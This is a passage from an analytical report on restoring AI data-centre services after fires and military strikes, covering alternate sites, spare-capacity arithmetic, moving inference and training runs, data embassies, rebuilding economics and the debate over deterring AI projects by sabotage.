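The alternate site must hold current copies of the weights and the customers' data, and staff must be able to log in and start everything. BCG, a consultancy that analysed the Gulf strikes, warns that many companies keep their login systems, encryption keys and management software in one region. If they lose that region, they can't operate the machines they still have elsewhere, which BCG calls a "recovery outage". An operator might send an encrypted copy of its weights abroad every week but keep the only key on a server in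 the building that is damaged. BCG recommends emergency passwords, printed instructions and computing capacity that is already set up in another region.

The operator should decide in advance which models may run at which sites, because security is easy to overlook in an emergency. A leading model's weights are worth stealing, and a hall rented in a hurry may have weaker locks, more visitors and unfamiliar staff. The operator might therefore keep its most capable model at its own sites and run only smaller ones in rented halls.

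### The Daejeon fire

When the South Korean government's Daejeon data centre caught fire on 26 September 2025, few of the government's systems were ready to run in its other data centres. The National Information Resources Service (NIRS) kept about 1,600 government systems in Daejeon, Gwangju and Daegu. The fire started at about 8:15 p.m. in a fifth-floor computer room while contractors were moving lithium batteries, and it burned for nearly 22 hours. State auditors found that two unlicensed subcontractors had not switched off the power to the battery rack, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). Financial News' *BAI* (2026) reports that NIRS already knew that lithium batteries in computer rooms were a fire risk.

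An initial count found 647 affected systems. The fire had destroyed 96, and staff had shut down the other 551 to protect them from the heat, BEST Magazine reports. The final count was 709. The main government website, mobile identity cards and the system for booking cremations stopped working. Officials lost their email and used private messaging apps instead.

The table shows how quickly the systems were restored, based on Asia News Network's *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*, DiskInternals' *Government Services Recovery* (2025), which relays figures from the Yonhap news agency, and several articles in The Asia Business Daily, including *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored... 21 Days After Incident* and *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*.

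| Date in 2025 | Days after the fire | Restored |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | 3 | Under 10% of services |
| 13 October | 17 | 260 of 709 systems (36.7%) |
| 17 October | 21 | Half |
| 1 November | 36 | 653 systems (92.1%) |
| 30 December | 95 | All 709 |

The fire spared more than 600 of these systems, yet after 17 days fewer than half that number were running. The spared systems probably depended on electricity, cooling or shared equipment in the damaged building. The most important systems did not all come back first. W.Media's *South Korea DC fire* reports that 8 of the 40 systems in the top category were still down when 63.5% of systems were working.

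Three days after the fire, the government planned to move the damaged systems to a cloud at its Daegu centre. By 13 October it had chosen only 20 for the move, although it said the number might rise. NIRS put the rest in other rooms at Daejeon, with new equipment due on 15 October, and aimed to have them working by 20 November. The last three systems to return, on 29 December, were among those that went to Daegu. This doesn't prove that relocation is slower, because officials may have sent the hardest systems there. But Daegu was not a hot site for them, because engineers had to set up each system in a new environment and agree the details with its ministry and a private cloud company during the outage.

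Very few of the Daejeon systems had a working substitute elsewhere. The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* cites a member of parliament's figures that only 4.3% of Daejeon's servers had a disaster-recovery system and none of the 96 destroyed systems did. The newspaper also reports that only 352 systems had remote backup. A backup preserves the records, but someone still has to find machines and rebuild the system.

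The government had completed a backup centre in Gongju in 2023 but had not yet opened it. The Asia Business Daily's *Gongju Center, Intended as Backup for Daejeon National Information Resources* concludes that opening it on time would not have helped, because the centre lacked the systems needed to take over.

One of the destroyed systems, G-Drive, had no backup, so all 858 terabytes (TB) on it were lost. Officials could each store up to 30 gigabytes of work documents there. A ministry source said that G-Drive was too large to back up. That is a weak excuse for a national government, because about 43 hard drives of 20 TB each could hold one copy, and a link of 10 gigabits per second could send it to another city in about eight days. After that, NIRS would have had to send only the changes.

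Parliament approved 392.4 billion won (roughly $270 million) for emergency equipment, a move to private clouds, better disaster recovery and the gradual relocation of the Daejeon centre. 최 (2026) reports in *공공정보시스템 1시간내 복구...국정자원 대전센터 폐쇄* that, under a plan announced in October 2026, the most important systems should recover within an hour of a disaster. ZDNet Korea reports that 97 major systems will have disaster recovery by 2028 and that the Daejeon centre will close in 2030.

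### How full can each site be?

Even a perfectly prepared alternate site needs room for the extra work. Suppose an operator has N equal sites and wants to survive the loss of any k of them without cutting service. If each site normally uses a share u of its capacity, the total work is N × u sites' worth. After the loss, N − k sites remain, so the work fits only if N × u is no more than N − k. Dividing both sides by N gives the rule:

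**highest safe use of each site = (N − k) ÷ N**

| Number of sites | To survive losing one | Losing two | Losing three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | – | – |
| 3 | 67% | 33% | – |
| 6 | 83% | 67% | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% | 70% |

Spreading the same work over more sites makes it cheaper to protect against losing one. With two sites, half of all the machines must be spare to cover that loss, but with ten sites only a tenth must be. Covering the loss of several sites is expensive. If six sites have 100 MW each, covering three losses instead of one means lowering their use from 83% to 50%. This frees another 200 MW, which would cost about $1.6 billion a year if the machines stood idle.

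Nobody outside Yandex knows how full its six sites were. If all six had been the same size and 75% full, they would have held four and a half sites' worth of work, and the three that escaped the strikes could have run only two-thirds of it.

Sites differ in size, and an attacker may well pick the largest. To plan for losing k sites, the operator should keep spare capacity across the network equal to the total capacity of its k largest sites. Suppose six sites have 60, 40, 40, 20, 20 and 20 MW, or 200 MW in all. Losing the largest leaves 140 MW, so the safe level of use is 70%, rather than the 83% for six equal sites. Losing the three largest leaves 60 MW, or 30%. The type of machine also matters, because ordinary servers can't run a large AI model and accelerators can't replace storage.

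The rule applies only to work that has to continue. If six sites are full but half their work can be interrupted, such as experiments, an operator can lose three sites and still run everything that has to continue. The operator can therefore avoid most of the $1.6 billion if it is willing to stop the experiments, possibly for a year or more.

### Moving users

Serving users is easy to divide because each request is mostly independent. One copy of a model runs on a few accelerators, or at most a few racks, so the operator can start copies wherever it finds machines and send some of the users to each. Ten sites with 5 MW free at each can carry half the work of the 100 MW example site.

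Distance matters little for a chatbot. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through fibre, so a site 5,000 km away adds about 50 milliseconds to a round trip. Few users would notice that in an answer that takes several seconds to write, although it could matter for live speech or for controlling a machine. The operator has to keep copying accounts and saved conversations to the other site, because they change constantly.

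If there are too few machines, the operator can shorten answers, postpone non-urgent jobs or switch some requests to a smaller model. If the smaller model needs a quarter of the computing for each answer, sending it two-thirds of the requests would halve the total work, because those requests would need a sixth of the original computing and the rest would still need a third. At the example site, the two clean halls alone could then answer every request once they restart, two to six weeks after the strike.

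But the smaller model will make more mistakes. A business that has tested its product with the large one may prefer a slow answer, or none, to unknowingly getting a worse one. Operators should tell such customers when switching models and let them refuse.

### Moving a training run

In ordinary training, groups of machines work together on one model. Each group processes its own share of the data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The groups then combine their results before any starts the next step, so if one group stops, the others have to wait. To move the run, the operator therefore needs a large linked cluster elsewhere, a recent checkpoint and the training data.

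Suppose the example site is training a model with one trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that become its weights. A training checkpoint includes both the parameters and the running averages that guide training, so it takes about 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 TB in total. A 100 Gbps link running at half its nominal speed can copy this in 37 minutes.

The operator starts sending a checkpoint to another city every six hours, including at noon and 6 p.m. A drone destroys the storage at 6:30 p.m., seven minutes before the second copy is complete. The newest usable copy is from noon, so the run loses six and a half hours of work. At the lower income estimate, that time is worth about $590,000 for the whole 100 MW site. Sending a copy every hour would reduce the worst loss to about an hour and 37 minutes, or roughly $150,000.

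These sums are small compared with the $66 million cost of each month without machines. A run that moves to a cluster half the size needs only 13 hours to repeat the lost work, but if it had two months left, it will now need four.

Training data can take much longer to copy than the checkpoint. Fifteen trillion tokens (pieces of words) at 4 bytes each come to 60 TB, which the same link can copy in under three hours. A video collection might be 10,000 TB, which would take more than 18 days. The operator should copy a collection that large to the alternate site before an outage.

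### Can one run use several sites?

If no single cluster is free, the operator might combine several. Meta already spreads training over several buildings. According to *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), the company trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building and moved to more than 100,000 GPUs across buildings for Llama 4. Only 11.3% of the traffic passes between buildings. The slowest 1% of messages between buildings took at least 85 microseconds, compared with 40 within a building.

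Meta's buildings were fairly close together. Between regions more than 200 km apart, Li and colleagues expect delays of up to several milliseconds and at most an eighth of the bandwidth available inside a building. In tests and simulations, their optimiser for dividing the work made training up to 65% faster than Meta's production settings. But the buildings still have to train in step, so losing one stops the whole run until engineers restart it on the others. Spreading the run over more buildings also gives an attacker more places to interrupt it.

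Slow links can make it useless to split training across sites. *GeoTrain* (2026) simulated training across three sites with connections of 0.5 to 100 Gbps. At the lowest speeds, the planning software put all the work on one site, because the machines would have spent too long waiting for data. It used several sites only as the bandwidth rose. After an attack, one modest cluster may therefore finish sooner than three poorly connected ones.

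Google researchers have tested a method that avoids much of the waiting. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, divide the machines into independent groups called learners. It works as follows:

1. Each learner has its own copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data, without waiting for the others.
2. The model is split into 24 fragments. At each step, a learner sends one fragment to a central program and receives an updated one, while it continues training.
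3. The central program merges the fragments from whichever learners have reported. It can proceed with only one, but waits briefly for others if there is time.
4. If a learner fails, the program leaves it out. When the learner returns, it copies the current state from another learner and rejoins.

Google's announcement, Douillard's *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026), reports that training across eight simulated data centres needed 0.84 Gbps of bandwidth instead of 198 Gbps. Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 Gbps, more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods.

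The researchers then simulated 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average. With eight learners, the system used 88% of its capacity for useful work. Conventional training used 58% when it could continue on fewer chips and 27% when it could not. Both methods produced models of about the same quality. A model with 5 billion parameters averaged 69.8 on text tests after training with simulated failures, compared with 69.7 for a conventionally trained model.

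This method is promising for recovery. If eight equal sites each ran one learner and a drone destroyed one site, the other seven could continue at seven-eighths of the speed, with no restart. Google's tests included the loss of whole learners. The method also works with mixed hardware and with machines that are free only some of the time, which an operator is likely to be left with after an attack. When the team made three times as many extra machines available for half of the computing, training took 38% less time, compared with 20% less for conventional training.

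The main doubt is whether quality holds up in the biggest models, which have many times more parameters than the 12 billion in the largest model tested in these experiments. Nobody has publicly shown that it does, though the team found that the method compares better with conventional training as models grow. An operator would also have to set up its run this way before the attack and keep the central program, or a copy of it, away from the site it might lose.

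Larger designs exist on paper. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* judged it technically feasible to spread a 10-gigawatt training run over 23 sites joined by 4,800 km of fibre. According to Glenn K. Lockwood, Microsoft says its network between AI sites supports up to 400 terabits per second, so bandwidth is unlikely to be its main problem. A company that rents whatever halls it can find will have much slower links. For such a company, scattered sites are still a poor replacement for one large cluster, but no longer a hopeless one.

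### Who can provide the site?

The table compares five ways to arrange 25 MW of capacity elsewhere. The figure for reserved cloud uses the market rent from the rebuilding bill, and the figures for mutual aid and modular units are assumptions.

| Arrangement | AI work can start in | Yearly cost before use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's other regions | Minutes to hours | Little, if the machines do interruptible work | The operator's other projects stop |
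| Reserved cloud capacity | Minutes to hours | About $310 million | The full price is due even if nothing happens |
| Mutual aid between rivals | Days | Little | The partner may be full or unwilling |
| Empty powered shell | 8–15 months, or about 2 with rescued racks | $45 million | No machines |
| Modular units | Weeks, with racks in stock | Over $200 million | Stored racks lose value |

**Other regions** are the best option for a company that has data centres there, because it already knows the equipment and can decide whose work to stop to make room. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that the biggest cloud companies can shift work between regions relatively quickly, except where governments have tied classified systems too closely to one place.

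**Reserved cloud capacity** makes sense only if the operator uses it every day. The operator could run experiments there and interrupt them in an emergency to make room for work from the damaged site. A cheaper contract that lets it rent machines only "if available" is nearly worthless after an attack, because everybody will be trying to rent them at the same time.

**Mutual aid** means that two organisations agree to host each other's work. Swanson and colleagues call this a reciprocal agreement, and warn that each partner must be able to carry the other's work as well as its own. By the spare-capacity rule, two companies with equal capacity could host all of each other's work only if each kept half of it free. The partners also have to decide in advance whose systems come first, and test that their software and security measures are compatible.

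An agreement between AI rivals would be harder still. The host could win the victim's customers by doing nothing, and the victim might not trust the host with its weights. Competition authorities may also object if rivals share details of their capacity. A narrow agreement looks more realistic. Ten companies could each promise 2% of their accelerators to any member that is hit, to serve its essential users, such as hospitals and emergency services. If the companies were equal in size, the other nine would provide 18% of the victim's capacity, which might be enough for those users. Yandex sent customers to competitors in October without any such guarantee.

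**Empty shells** cost little if they are already part of a building programme. A company that opens several halls a year will often have one with power and cooling but no racks, and can send rescued machines there. It should check that the hall's pipes and voltages match the machines.

**Modular units** are containers with the racks, cooling and electrical equipment already installed. Swanson and colleagues say a supplier can often deliver a mobile site within 24 hours, although setting it up takes longer. That is plausible for a few office servers, but a container with 1 MW of IT load would hold only seven Fairwater-type racks. Replacing one hall would take about 25 containers and a site with about 31 MW of electricity. Containers are more practical for the small systems that everything else needs, such as logins, network control and storage.

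### When everyone calls at once

Selling the same spare machines to several customers carries the same risk as pooling spare hardware. Suppose a provider has one spare 25 MW hall and sells ten companies the right to use it. If each company independently has a 2% chance of needing it each year, two or more will need it in only about 1.6% of years. But if the companies have sites in the same war zone, one week of strikes could bring five claims, and four of those customers would get nothing.

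Swanson and colleagues warned about this in 2010, when computing capacity was much easier to find, and the present shortage makes the promise weaker. Few providers have a hall of idle accelerators, so honouring the contract may require moving out another tenant who also has one. Rest of World notes that operators have more bargaining power because demand for capacity exceeds supply. A customer may also struggle to find out how many others hold the same right.

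How long a company can use an alternate site also matters. Older recovery contracts cover short emergencies, and US federal agencies plan to run their essential functions from an alternate site for up to 30 days. But the example site needs 16 to 33 months to recover fully, so a company that had to leave its alternate site after three months would face a second outage.

### Can the work leave the country?

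The safest alternate site may be abroad, out of the attacker's reach. Ukraine's parliament lifted restrictions on moving critical data to foreign clouds only about a week before the full-scale invasion of February 2022. Ukraine has kept such data on servers in allied European countries, which Fortune credits with limiting the damage from Russian attacks. Yandex could not do the same under Russia's data storage rules.

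A **data embassy** is a more formal arrangement, in which one country stores data in another under an agreement that the owner's laws still apply to it. Estonia signed the first such agreement with Luxembourg in 2017, ten years after cyberattacks knocked out its banks, newspapers and government websites. The records it copied there included the tax registry, according to EnterpriseAM. The site can also run essential services, as the legal scholar Mando Rachovitsa explains in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model*, 2026), so in principle Estonia's government could keep working even if it lost control of its territory.

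Monaco followed in 2021, also in Luxembourg. The strikes of March 2026 drew much more attention to data embassies. *Boom in data embassies predicted as nations combat ‘digital bullseye’ risk* (Davison, 2026) reports a forecast by the research company Gartner that at least 15% of countries in volatile regions will have such agreements by 2029, up from only a few today. That may be optimistic, because no international treaty covers data embassies. Each pair of countries has to negotiate its own terms, which took Estonia years.

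Some Gulf states have been more interested in hosting other countries' data than in sending their own abroad. In *Data embassies* (Internet Policy Review), Nighat Nighat of the Aapti Institute describes Bahrain's 2018 law on hosting foreign data and a Saudi draft law of April 2025. India has discussed a data embassy in the UAE. Bahrain presented itself as neutral ground, yet AWS lost its whole region there to the war. An agreement about whose law applies to the data would not have prevented the drone attacks, so a country choosing a host should first consider who might attack that host.

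Nighat's main criticism is that data embassies may offer only nominal independence, because even Estonia's depended on foreign companies such as Microsoft and Dell, and the Saudi plans rely on American chips and cloud software. This is a good reason to keep copies with more than one supplier, but a weaker argument against using data embassies to protect data from bombs, since a copy in Luxembourg would survive an attack on Tallinn whoever made the server.

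EnterpriseAM describes another proposal for the Gulf, in which companies would do their main computing in a safer region such as the EU and keep only small local sites to store frequently used data and do light processing. If a drone hit one of these sites, traffic would go straight to Europe. The plan would suit a chatbot, whose users can tolerate an extra delay of 50 milliseconds or so, but it would leave the Gulf states without much of the AI industry they have been trying to build. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger of the University of Oxford told Rest of World that companies might instead choose many small data centres. These would be harder to destroy all at once, but more expensive to run and less efficient.

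All these plans can conflict with **data-localisation rules**, which require companies to keep some kinds of data inside the country. Governments favour these rules because data at home is harder for a foreign court to seize, and no foreign government can switch off the servers in a dispute. But in wartime the rules can leave every copy within range of the same drones. Nada Ilhab of the consultancy Access Partnership told Rest of World that the Gulf strikes may push governments towards allowing copies in several regions.

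A government could keep its rules on where data is stored but let banks and hospitals hold encrypted copies in approved countries, with the keys kept at home and a second set at an embassy. The foreign host could not read the data, and the owner could release the keys if the domestic site burned. This would protect the records at little cost, but to restore a service the owner would also need machines abroad and permission to use them.

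Localisation rules may allow part of an AI service to move abroad. Model weights usually fall outside rules on personal records, so a company could often store them abroad in advance. But running the service there would also send each user's question across the border, and some questions, such as a patient's to a medical chatbot, contain personal data. BCG advises companies to check such rules before they test a move to another region. If the regulator refuses, the company still has time to look for a second site at home.

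## What if the attacker can strike again?

Unlike a fire, an attacker can return as soon as the owner has repaired the damage. Cheap repairs may still be worthwhile, but filling a burned hall with new accelerators is worthwhile only if the chance of losing it again is below about 12% a year, and often not even then. Recovery times also matter to governments, because a country that can restore its computing quickly gives a rival less reason to attack, or perhaps a reason to attack harder.

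### Repairs within range

After a fire, a crew can usually work without interruption once engineers have made the building safe. In a war, the crew may have to leave whenever the sirens sound, and the manufacturers' engineers may refuse to come. If technicians could enter the example site's sooty hall on only three days out of seven, the slower estimate for cleaning it would grow from 11 weeks to about 26.

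Access to the site matters less while the operator is waiting for equipment, because a factory abroad can build a replacement transformer even if nobody can enter the damaged yard. The operator should therefore order the transformer at once and ask the supplier to deliver it to a warehouse outside the attacker's range.

The attacker may also return with a bigger weapon. Drones damaged Amazon's Bahrain region in March, and Tom's Hardware reports that cruise missiles later struck the site. Iranian state media claimed the site was "destroyed", which may be an exaggeration. A cruise missile usually carries a much larger warhead than an attack drone, so a wall designed to stop the drones might not have stopped the missiles.

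Alternate sites can become targets too. According to an analysis from the Modern War Institute at West Point, an attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai about a month after the first strikes on Amazon. Iran then declared 18 large technology companies legitimate targets, including Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle. A customer who left Amazon for another big American provider in the Gulf would still have been relying on a company on Iran's list.

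An operator can try to keep its reserves and new sites secret, as Yandex has done with its new availability zones. A transformer in an ordinary warehouse is easier to hide than a working AI site, which needs a substation and gives off a lot of heat.

### Rebuild, protect, disperse or leave

| Choice | Effect on the risk | Main drawback | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild as before | None | The next strike may destroy the new hardware | Places where the fighting has ended |
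| Rebuild with protection | Fewer weapons get through | Cooling and power equipment stays exposed | Work that has to remain in the country |
| Disperse | Each strike disables less | Training may run more slowly | Chatbots, storage, essential services |
| Leave | The attacker may be unable to reach the new site | Permits, data rules, lost local customers | Most commercial work |

Whether rebuilding is worthwhile depends on how likely another strike is. Suppose the owner of the example site rebuilds and re-equips the burned hall at the low prices in the rebuilding bill, $207 million for the building and $650 million for the hardware. At the higher estimate of income, the hall earns about $300 million a year after paying for electricity, and its other costs are about $200 million. That leaves $100 million a year to cover the risk of losing the $857 million, so rebuilding breaks even when the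 yearly chance of another such loss is about 12%. At the lower estimate, income only just covers the costs, leaving no margin for the risk of another strike. The owner would probably have to bear the loss itself, since ordinary insurance excludes war.

Smaller repairs are much easier to justify. A $6 million transformer that lets 18 MW of idle machines run pays for itself in about two weeks. An operator might sensibly install it even if it expected another strike within months, unless it could move the machines somewhere safer. The operator can also order the transformer and clear the wreckage first, and delay the riskiest spending, on new racks, for as long as their lead time allows. By then it will know more about whether the war is ending.

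Protection can make rebuilding worthwhile, but the budget for it is limited. With a 20% yearly chance of losing the hall, the expected loss is $171 million a year, more than the $100 million surplus. If walls, nets and shelters halved the chance, the expected loss would fall to about $86 million. The remaining $14 million of yearly surplus would pay for roughly $95 million of construction, if owning and maintaining the defences cost 15% of their price each year. This calculation leaves out the income the owner would lose during another outage.

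The protection also has to cover whatever the hall depends on. Karl Mueller of RAND, in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), warns that a partial defence may achieve little, because the attacker can target the weak points that remain. A concrete roof over the accelerators would not keep them running if an attacker destroyed unprotected chillers outside.

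### Going underground

The UAE has considered underground data centres, where rock and concrete would protect the accelerators but make no difference to the need for cooling. Removing 100 MW of heat from a tunnel with water that warms by 10°C would require pumping about 2.4 cubic metres a second, and the water would then have to release that heat at the surface or in the sea. Norway's Lefdal data centre, in a former mine, uses cold fjord water for cooling. The Gulf's seawater is much warmer, so an underground site there would probably need large chillers, which would be hard to bury.

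A strike on the surface equipment could still stop an underground site. The owner would have to replace chillers, which takes 5 to 10 months, or transformers, which takes longer, but would keep its most expensive hardware and the data stored with it. That could be worth the extra cost for a bank or a ministry that has to keep its records in the country, though a commercial AI company would usually do better to move elsewhere.

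Evidence on investors' choices in the Gulf is mixed. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of a planned 5-gigawatt complex in the UAE, but by September 2026, about 16 months after the plan became public, it had not signed a lease. The war can't be the only reason, since it began more than halfway through that period. Another developer, Pure Data Centre Group, paused its projects because of the fighting. But the Modern War Institute finds that investors are still putting money into Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have committed to data centres of several gigawatts. Cheap energy may outweigh the danger for some investors, or they may expect the war to end before their buildings open.

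### One large site or several small ones?

Many companies are concentrating their computing further. The Modern War Institute lists an 11-gigawatt site in Texas, 110 times the size of the example site, and a 7.2-gigawatt one in Montana. A proposed campus in Utah would have its own gas pipeline and a nine-gigawatt power station. No single drone could destroy a campus that large, but damage to a shared pipeline or substation could stop much of it.

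Dispersal helps most against an attacker who can get only a few weapons through. If an operator spreads 1,000 MW over ten equal sites and each successful strike shuts down one site, three strikes disable 30% of the computing, whereas one strike would disable all of it at a single site. But if every site, large or small, has the same 5% chance of being shut down in a year, the average loss is 5% of capacity either way, and dispersal only makes a total loss less likely. A single campus is also easier to defend, because one air-defence battery may cover all of it.

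Duplicating the power equipment adds little to the cost. Two 50 MW sites with one spare transformer each would need four 75 MVA units in total, one more than the three at the example site. The extra unit costs $3 million to $6 million, on a project worth about $3.8 billion. Extra land, guards and staff cost more than the transformer, but probably still a small share of the total.

For training, the slower links between sites may cost far more than the duplicate equipment. Suppose that spreading 100 MW over four sites slows a training run by 10%. At the lower estimate of income, that costs about $79 million a year. A strike that shuts one site for a year costs $790 million if all the machines are there, but only about $198 million if a quarter of them are. Dispersal pays if the yearly chance of such a strike is above 13%. If better training methods cut the slowdown to 2%, the threshold falls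 below 3%. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo method might reduce the slowdown that far.

Chatbots run almost as well from several small sites as from one large one, so an operator in a dangerous region could split the machines that serve its users among small sites and move its model training abroad.

### The case for deterrence by sabotage

Recovery time also affects whether countries can deter one another from building dangerous AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang discuss superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. They argue that the US and China can restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any project that might give one of them sole control of it. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The argument depends on five premises:

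1. **A rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival.** Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that once AI systems do AI research by themselves, a small lead could become total military dominance, or the developer could lose control. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, expects slower and more uneven progress, with no single moment that brings dominance.
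2. **The state would see the danger in time.** Hendrycks and Khoja point to projections that automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replies that it could happen faster, and that a foreign government would struggle to tell when a project had crossed the line.
3. **Sabotage would delay the project long enough to matter.** This premise depends directly on recovery time.
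4. **The state would dare to attack.** Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that even a cyberattack could be too dangerous, because the US has said it might answer a sufficiently damaging one with a nuclear strike.
5. **The rival would hold back rather than be attacked.** Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state which abandons its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state which carried on regardless would have to spend heavily on protection, and that this would slow it down too.

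Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* condenses the argument into three claims, with probabilities of 70%, 60% and 60%. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that such threats or attacks will slow AI development by at least six months. The percentages are one researcher's judgement, but the six-month threshold can be compared with actual recovery times.

### How much delay does a strike buy?

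Wildeford and Delaney object that a country can rebuild destroyed data centres or move its training elsewhere, but they don't estimate how long either would take. The effect on a long project is roughly:

**delay = share of computing lost × months until it returns**

The table applies this to a project that still needs two years of computing and loses half its machines. The two longest recovery times come from the example site, and the attacker strikes again only after the owner has repaired the previous damage.

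| Recovery time | Delay from one strike | Strikes needed for a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 33 months | 16.5 months | 1 |
| 16 months | 8 months | 1 |
| 6 months | 3 months | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.5 months | 4 |

At today's recovery times, one strike could be enough if it disabled half the project's computing. Disabling that much computing in the US would take a very large attack. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the US in May 2025, and estimates that the biggest US technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing this year. At the example site's price, that would pay for about 176 such sites, or one every two days. The country could replace a single lost site through its normal construction programme.

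A single training run is more vulnerable than the country, since all its machines may be on one campus. Its owner could still cut the delay to days if it has a recent checkpoint and can free a large enough cluster elsewhere.

MIRI expects sabotage to slow AI development rather than stop it. If an attacker corrupts a training run, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint. Malware that destroys hardware may reach only part of it before someone cuts the power. Even Stuxnet, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that the critique describes, the US and China repeatedly sabotaged each other's projects, but neither side stopped. The exercises were few and show what the players thought plausible rather than what would happen.

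Hendrycks and Khoja's best reply is that powerful states could slow recovery by blocking the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models a similar contest, in which each country tries to expand its supply of accelerators, electricity, water, data and skilled workers while its rival tries to reduce it. These resources take different lengths of time to replace, and a surplus of one can't make up for a lack of another. Spare accelerators would therefore be of little use to a country that had lost its power supply.

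### Would faster recovery prevent attacks or provoke them?

Mueller lists redundancy and the "capacity for reconstitution" among the ways to deter an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want the US to deter conflict partly by making its AI industry more resilient. Mazarr draws a parallel with the Cold War, when each side was safer because the other could not disarm it with a first strike. He favours dispersing, hiding and hardening AI sites for the same reason.

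Fast recovery deters attacks best when they are expensive. Mueller notes that if an attack costs almost nothing, there is little reason not to try it, even with a tiny chance of success. A drone can cost less than a single AI server, so a country at war might keep sending them at a well-protected site. Fast recovery would then limit the damage but not stop the attacks.

Fast recovery might also lead to bigger attacks. In the table, an attacker that wants a six-month delay has to strike four times if its rival recovers in three months. The attacker might instead hit more sites at once, or choose targets that take longer to replace. MIRI warns that a state which can't stop a project by sabotage may threaten targets unrelated to AI, with a much greater risk of uncontrolled escalation. A rival that saw large reserves and underground halls being built might attack before they were ready.

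Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise against protecting AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. They think a race between heavily protected projects would invite panic. Delaney suggests that people who want mutual deterrence to work might favour building data centres in remote places, where an enemy could sabotage them with less loss of life. That would be odd advice for an operator that serves hospitals, and private companies are unlikely to leave expensive sites exposed for the sake of strategic stability.

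Mueller accepts that a country can't maximise both its protection and the vulnerability that reassures its rivals, but he thinks many resilience measures threaten nobody. That seems right for most of what an ordinary operator needs. A copy of a bank's records or a spare transformer does little to help a country dominate its rivals. But if a country hid a reserve large enough to restart the most advanced training after an attack, a rival could reasonably see it as preparation for a race. Such a reserve would also complicate MIRI's alternative of setting limits much earlier, on chip production or on the amount of computing in one place, because inspectors would have to count accelerators in warehouses as well as those in use.

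The wars of 2026 provide only indirect evidence on these questions. They show that states will attack data centres and then strike them again, and that services can recover long before buildings do. Russia's nuclear weapons did not stop Ukraine from hitting Yandex, though the two countries had already been at war for years. Neither Ukraine's campaign nor Iran's tested whether a threat of sabotage can persuade a government to hold back in peacetime. The Modern War Institute explains Iran's strikes as a way to punish American companies and their customers and to threaten more attacks, which is a different aim from stopping a superintelligence project.

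The timing of the repeat strikes doesn't show that fast recovery provokes attacks either. The October strikes on data centres used by Sberbank and VKontakte came before Yandex had restored its own services. Amazon's region in Bahrain was already badly damaged when it was hit again, so slow recovery did not protect it.

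## How are the three measures combined and tested in one plan?

The best-value plan for the example site costs about $1.1 million a year and consists of a spare transformer and a cleaning crew on retainer. Adding a warm alternate site costs nearly 70 times as much and pays for itself only if the operator expects such a strike every two to seven years. But spares and contracts restore nothing in the first week, so a service needed sooner than that requires machines at another site.

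### The usual method, and what it assumes

Swanson and colleagues set out seven steps for US agencies: write a policy, work out what an outage would harm, take preventive measures, choose recovery strategies, write the plan, test it and keep it up to date. ISO 22301, the international standard for business continuity, follows a similar sequence. Its current edition, *Security and resilience* (2019), arranges the work as a repeating cycle of planning, doing, checking and improving. ISO is revising the standard, and the comment period on one draft closed in May, according to ISO's *Security and resilience* (2026).

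Neither document is about bombing. Swanson and colleagues leave specific types of incident and the recovery of whole buildings to other plans. ISO's brochure on the standard (2024) lists floods, cyberattacks, IT breakdowns, supply problems and the loss of skilled staff as examples of threats.

The steps still work after an attack, but some of the assumptions behind them don't hold. Swanson and colleagues recommend an alternate site that the same hazard is unlikely to reach, but an attacker, unlike a flood, might target that site next. A planner preparing for accidents can also give less weight to an unlikely combination of failures. An attacker may choose that combination because it takes longest to repair. KPMG therefore advises operators to design for several systems failing at once and for recovery in stages.

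### Ranking the services

The operator first estimates what each service's users lose for each day it is down. The table lists these losses for the example site, using invented services and harm figures.

| Service | IT load | Harm per day offline | Recovery time objective | Recovery point objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency-call system | 1 MW | Risk to life | 15 minutes | 1 minute |
| Logins, keys and network control | 1 MW | Nothing else can run | 15 minutes | 1 minute |
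| Chatbot for businesses | 30 MW | $2 million, including lost customers | 1 hour | 5 minutes |
| Free chatbot | 18 MW | $0.5 million | 1 day | 1 hour |
| Training run | 40 MW | $0.9 million | 2 weeks | 6 hours |
| Experiments | 10 MW | $0.1 million | None | 1 day |

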